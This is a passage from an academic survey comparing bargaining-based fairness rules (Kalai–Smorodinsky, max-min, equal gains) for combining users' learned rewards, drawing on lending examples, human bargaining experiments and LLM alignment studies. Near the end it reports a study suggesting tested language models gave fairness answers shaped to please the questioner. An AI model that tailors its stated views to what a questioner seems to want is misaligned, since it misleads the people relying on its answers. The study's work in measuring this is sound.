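| Refuse | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 11% |

Raw max-min chooses the smaller loan. KS chooses the full loan if every disagreement point is zero, because 0.30 is a larger share of the bank's best case than 0.45 is of the applicant's. If the disagreement point is each party's least favourite decision, KS also chooses the smaller loan. The most natural disagreement point is a refusal, which is what happens without a deal, but this bank likes refusing best, so it has nothing to gain and its fraction is undefined. Any count of how often the two rules disagree would therefore depend heavily on the choice of disagreement point.

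Applying the rule to one applicant at a time prevents trades between cases, just as bargaining prompt by prompt does. Such trades might suit the bank and the regulator, which are parties to every decision. But an applicant gains nothing from a stranger's loan, so a trade would be hard to justify to the person refused.

To choose between rules, Vineis and colleagues score each one on measures such as accuracy, parity and profit. They rescale every measure to run from 0 for the worst rule to 1 for the best, then take a weighted sum. The operator still has to make value judgements when choosing the measures and weights, but this method makes those judgements visible. Adding one very bad rule can change which rule wins, because it widens the range of a measure and so shrinks the rescaled differences between the other rules on that measure.

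### From prediction error to learned rewards

In the census study, Han and colleagues argue for KS in a setting that already has a common unit, since an error of 0.1 in log income is the same size for every worker. They argue that such an error means something different in a group whose incomes are hard to predict, but a lender's mistake of a given size might well harm any applicant about equally. Someone who takes that view has good reason to compare gains directly. Rewards learned from pairwise choices have no common unit, so the argument for a scale-invariant rule is stronger for users of a language model than for census groups.

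The study's main finding does not apply to language models, though, because the ratio of two users' possible gains depends on the unknown scale of their rewards. We therefore cannot use the 27% figure to estimate how often two users have similar amounts at stake. The study's warning still applies, because equal gains and equal losses can treat people very differently when the possible gains are unequal, and with learned rewards an operator cannot check whether those gains are equal.

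The baseline is also harder to choose. Han and colleagues advise against one that is already a compromise between the groups, such as a model fitted to pooled data. With such a baseline, the possible gain would partly reflect an earlier choice about whom to serve, and a group that was happy with that choice would have little reason to bargain. Reference models are often compromises because engineers usually fine-tune them on a pooled set of example answers before preference training. By this standard, even the census baseline is questionable, since the overall average is the constant that best fits the pooled data and lies closest to the larger group. Han and colleagues say that changing the baseline defines a different bargaining problem, so an operator cannot treat the choice as a technical detail.

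For nonlinear models, Han and colleagues used a version of the algorithm described earlier, which moves weight towards the group with the lowest fraction. Its results were consistent with those from the full frontier, which is some evidence that the algorithm works for small predictors and two groups, where the right answer is known. For a language model, the operator would have no frontier to check the results against.

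### A travel planner with weights inspired by KS

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to plan trips for groups of travellers with conflicting needs. In such training, a second language model often acts as the judge and gives each plan a single score. Zheng and colleagues found this unreliable, because a judge asked to weight the travellers itself changed its weights when the same plan was reworded or reordered. With eight travellers, these changes typically moved the score by 14% of its standard deviation.

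Their method scores each traveller's satisfaction separately and fixes the weights before evaluating any plan. They cite Kalai and Smorodinsky for the principle that travellers who lose more by joining the group, compared with their ideal solo trip, should get more weight. But they define this loss as a difference in utility, which is closer to equal losses than to equal fractions. Calculating it would take too much computation, because every solo trip would have to be planned, so they instead give more weight to travellers whose requirements are harder to meet.

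The weights then go into an ordinary weighted sum, which can rank plans very differently from KS. In the paper's illustration, three travellers have weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and a plan that gives them satisfactions of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.55. A plan that satisfied the first traveller completely and the other two not at all would score 0.67, so the sum would prefer it. KS would reject that plan if everyone's disagreement point were 0 and ideal point were 1.

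On 650 test tasks, Zheng and colleagues' trained model scored 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for fairness, compared with 6.50 and 46.4 for a model trained on a judge's single score. The model before this training scored 6.17 and 48.1. Their method changes both how satisfaction is measured and how the travellers are weighted, so these results do not show that the weights helped. The training experiment did not include a model trained on the same separate scores with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weights. It also did not include KS or max-min, and there still appears to be no comparison of those two rules on rewards learned from real people.

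## Studies of people: which divisions bargainers and judges choose

Researchers have tested the bargaining axioms on people since the 1970s, usually by having two students bargain over a small amount of money. When each can see what the other could earn, they tend to equalise their earnings, even where the Nash solution and the KS rule both give a different division.

### Chips worth one cent or two

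Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, seated thirty pairs of male students face to face and gave each pair one of three tasks. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide. Another ten also had a dollar, but player 1 could take at most 60 cents. The last ten had 60 poker chips to divide, each worth two cents to player 1 and one cent to player 2. A pair that failed to agree got nothing from the bargain.

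All thirty pairs split the money equally. The table gives the cents for player 1 and player 2.

| Task | Nash | KS | Equal gains | All ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A dollar, player 1 limited to 60 cents | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 chips | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

The chips test scale invariance. If every chip were worth one cent to both players, symmetry would give them 30 each. A scale-invariant rule must keep that division when player 1's chips double in value, but the students gave player 1 only 20 chips.

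The result with the 60-cent limit counts against the KS rule but not against individual monotonicity, which the equal-gains rule also satisfies. Lifting the limit adds options and leaves the most player 2 can get at a dollar, so monotonicity requires only that player 1 does no worse, and player 1 got 50 cents either way. The equal split conflicts with monotonicity only if we also require scale invariance, which the chip result contradicts. Nydegger and Owen, however, took the 60-cent result as support for Nash's independence axiom over Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity.

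### Lottery tickets and hidden prizes

Nydegger and Owen had to assume that a cent was worth the same to a player however many cents they already had. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this assumption by having players divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, 40 tickets have an expected utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Changing the size of a prize then only rescales that player's utility.

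In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals and changed partners between games. The table shows how many more tickets player 1 got than player 2. Nash's solution predicts a difference of zero in every row.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Most tickets player 2 could take | KS | Equal expected money | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
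|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

In the third game, players who knew both prizes moved most of the way towards equal expected money, while those who did not know both split the tickets almost evenly. An even split agrees with KS when neither player faces a limit on tickets, because it gives each player half of their possible gain. But players with hidden prizes kept to the even split when player 2 could take only 60 tickets, where KS would give player 1 about 62 and player 2 about 38. They seem to have shared the tickets equally and ignored each other's best case.

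*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports a similar result with chips, in a study of 46 pairs. In one game, player 1 could get up to 150 chips or player 2 up to 75, and the possible compromises lay on a straight line between those extremes. Nash and KS both give 75 chips to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth mostly agreed on 50 each. So people violated scale invariance even without knowing each other's payoffs in money, because they could both count the chips.

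A number that both players can see does not always affect their agreement. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment that stated the lottery prizes in chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, divided the tickets about equally. Agreements shifted when players knew the money value of the prizes. In the experiment reported in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), one player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and the experimenters varied what each player knew. The agreement depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes, presumably because that player had more to gain from bringing up the difference.

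Bargainers also rarely wasted tickets for the sake of equality. In one game, player 1 could get up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither player's gain reduced the other's. Seventeen of 19 bargains ended at (60, 30), and only one at (30, 30). This favours leximin over a rule that discards some of one user's reward to make everyone equal. In another game, the players could share at most 90 tickets and player 2 could take at most 40. Ten of 19 bargains ended at (50, 40), which makes the lowest gain as high as possible and wastes nothing. None ended at the KS outcome of about (62, 28).

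### Twelve bargains in Paris and Tokyo

In a later experiment, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) compare KS directly with equal gains, Nash and three other rules. They recruited 210 people, nearly all students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens using a chat window, and the hens' eggs earned real money. Participants played up to twelve rounds, each with a new partner. The rounds varied in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each player would get without a deal, and whether one player paid tax on earnings above some level.

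When every hen laid one egg, almost everyone agreed on 75 hens each. When player 2's hens laid two eggs each, the most common agreement gave 100 hens to player 1 and 50 to player 2, so both earned the same amount. Navarro and Veszteg therefore reject scale invariance. Their data support both independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity. A tax that affected only earnings above those in the usual agreement made little difference, while one that ruled out the usual agreement generally left the taxed player with less.

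One rule they compared, equal division, gives both players the same total regardless of what they would get without a deal, so it amounts to raw max-min applied to money. Another, "deal-me-out", does the same unless an equal split would leave a player below their disagreement payoff. That player then gets exactly the disagreement payoff, and the other gets the rest.

| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that match it |
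|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Equal gains | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 45.5% |
| Proportional to disagreement payoffs | 23.0 | 19.3% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules often give the same division. Nash and KS differ only in rounds with a tax, because without one the frontier is a straight line and both give its midpoint. In one taxed round, KS would give the taxed player about 66 hens and the other 84, but the overwhelming majority chose 75 each. KS added some explanatory power when Navarro and Veszteg used all six rules together to predict the agreements. The ranking also depends on their choice of rounds, which they say is not balanced.

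The table only partly supports equal gains, because people often equalised *total* money and ignored what they would have had without a deal. In five rounds, equal totals left one player worse off than they would have been with no deal. When that player's loss was 17% of their disagreement payoff, about 32% of agreements still split the total equally. The share fell to about 19% when the loss was 44%, and no pair split the total equally when it was 62%. The disagreement point mattered to people, but less than the equal-gains rule assumes. Navarro and Veszteg got much the same results from 84 more volunteers who divided tokens instead of hens.

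### From money to learned rewards

These bargainers had a common unit and used it. Their choices support equal gains, or even equal totals, when an operator has a measure that users would accept as comparable. They provide little evidence about learned rewards, because the students violated scale invariance by relying on what they knew a chip or a hen was worth in cash, and learned rewards have no such known value. Telling users that one gained 6.15 and the other 0.615 would probably affect them as little as the unexplained chips affected players in 1981.

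The games with a limit on one player are stronger evidence against KS, because a change of units cannot explain their results. Players apparently did not think that a lower best case justified a smaller share. This may be because the experimenter imposed the limit arbitrarily. People might respond differently if one user could really benefit more than another from what the model can do, but none of these experiments tests that.

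### Judges with nothing at stake

Bargainers want money for themselves, so what they agree on may not be what they consider fair. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) instead used people's ethical judgements about how to divide goods between two others. They compared these judgements with several rules, including the sum, max-min, Nash and KS. They tried Nash and KS with three disagreement points: neither person gets anything, each gets half the goods, or each keeps only the goods that are of no use to the other. How well either rule matches people's judgements of fairness can therefore depend on the disagreement point.

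The reason for an inequality matters as well as its size. In *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, a survey in the same style, respondents had to divide 12 grapefruit justly between Jones and Smith. Smith might need more grapefruit than Jones, believe they are less nutritious, or have different tastes.

Suppose Jones and Smith divide 12 grapefruit, each worth 2 units to Jones and 1 to Smith. Equal gains gives Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith 8, so each gets 8 units. Maximizing the sum gives Jones all 12. Nash and KS give them 6 each if the disagreement point is zero. Giving Smith 8 seems right if the units are vitamins and Smith's body absorbs only half as much as Jones's. If the units measure enjoyment, it is much less clear why Smith should get twice as many for liking grapefruit half as much. Yaari and Bar-Hillel likewise treat needs, tastes and beliefs as separate grounds that might justify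 an unequal division.

A reward model fitted to pairwise choices cannot distinguish needs from tastes or mistaken beliefs. If one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, the user may need that answer, like its style or wrongly believe it is accurate. Even a perfect common scale would leave out the reason for the preference, which may be relevant to fairness, so an operator would have to find it out in another way.

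### Whether these answers should count

Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that a theory of justice, like any other theory, must be tested against evidence, in this case people's considered moral judgements. They follow Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we keep revising the axioms until further changes would do more harm than good. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, likewise argue that formal theories must take people's moral intuitions into account. Their respondents mostly saw effort as the main justification for differences in income, but disagreed strongly about rewards for innate ability.

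The case against treating people's choices as evidence of what is fair is stronger for bargains than for questionnaires. Roth and Schoumaker imagine someone who has bargained many times against opponents secretly instructed to let them have 80% of the money. The next opponent, who knows this history, takes a big risk by demanding more than 20%. In their experiment, different expectations could be self-sustaining and lead to different payoffs. An 80–20 split can therefore be stable without being fair. In most of Navarro and Veszteg's failed bargains, the player in the weaker position refused to take less than the other, even when the offer was better than no deal, which suggests that pride also plays a part.

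Questionnaires avoid these pressures, but, as Herreiner and Puppe (2007) acknowledge, critics often object that respondents have too little incentive to answer carefully. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also accept that at some point a good theory should prevail over judgements that conflict with it. An operator choosing a rule is more like an arbitrator than a bargainer, so outsiders' judgements seem the better guide. But these judgements cannot settle the choice between equal gains and KS for learned rewards, because they concern goods whose benefits the respondents could understand and compare.

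### Eliciting a welfare function

Instead of asking people to divide goods, one can present pairs of outcomes and work out which welfare function fits their choices. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, do this for functions that combine the harms s_i to different groups, with known weights w_i, as

(Σ w_i · s_i^p)^(1/p), where lower is better.

With p = 1 this is the weighted average harm, and as p grows it approaches the harm to the worst-off group. We can estimate a person's p from their choices. Suppose two groups have equal weights, and the person chooses between harms of (10, 0) and harms of (7, 7). The first outcome scores 5 when p = 1, about 7.1 when p = 2, and close to 10 when p is very large, while the second always scores 7. Someone who prefers (7, 7) must have a p above about 1.9. We can then replace (7, 7) with (8.5, 8.5) to test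 whether their p is above about 4.3, and continue narrowing the range.

Becquey and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the precision required. They tested the method on four language models, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, and needed at most ten questions on average. But the answers depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models appeared roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, and tended to appear more egalitarian when it started from the worst-off rule. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models were giving answers meant to please the questioner, and propose mixing in random dilemmas to weaken this effect. Until that works, an operator shouldn't treat one such estimate as a model's settled view of fairness, much less as a substitute for asking users.

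The method also measures how much priority someone gives the worst-off using a scale of harm that the researcher has already chosen. If harms are measured as Gauthier's relative concessions, the end of the family that gives the worst-off full priority is the KS rule. If they are measured as losses in units of reward, it is the equal-loss rule. Even if someone answers every question consistently, their answers therefore might not show which of these two rules they prefer.
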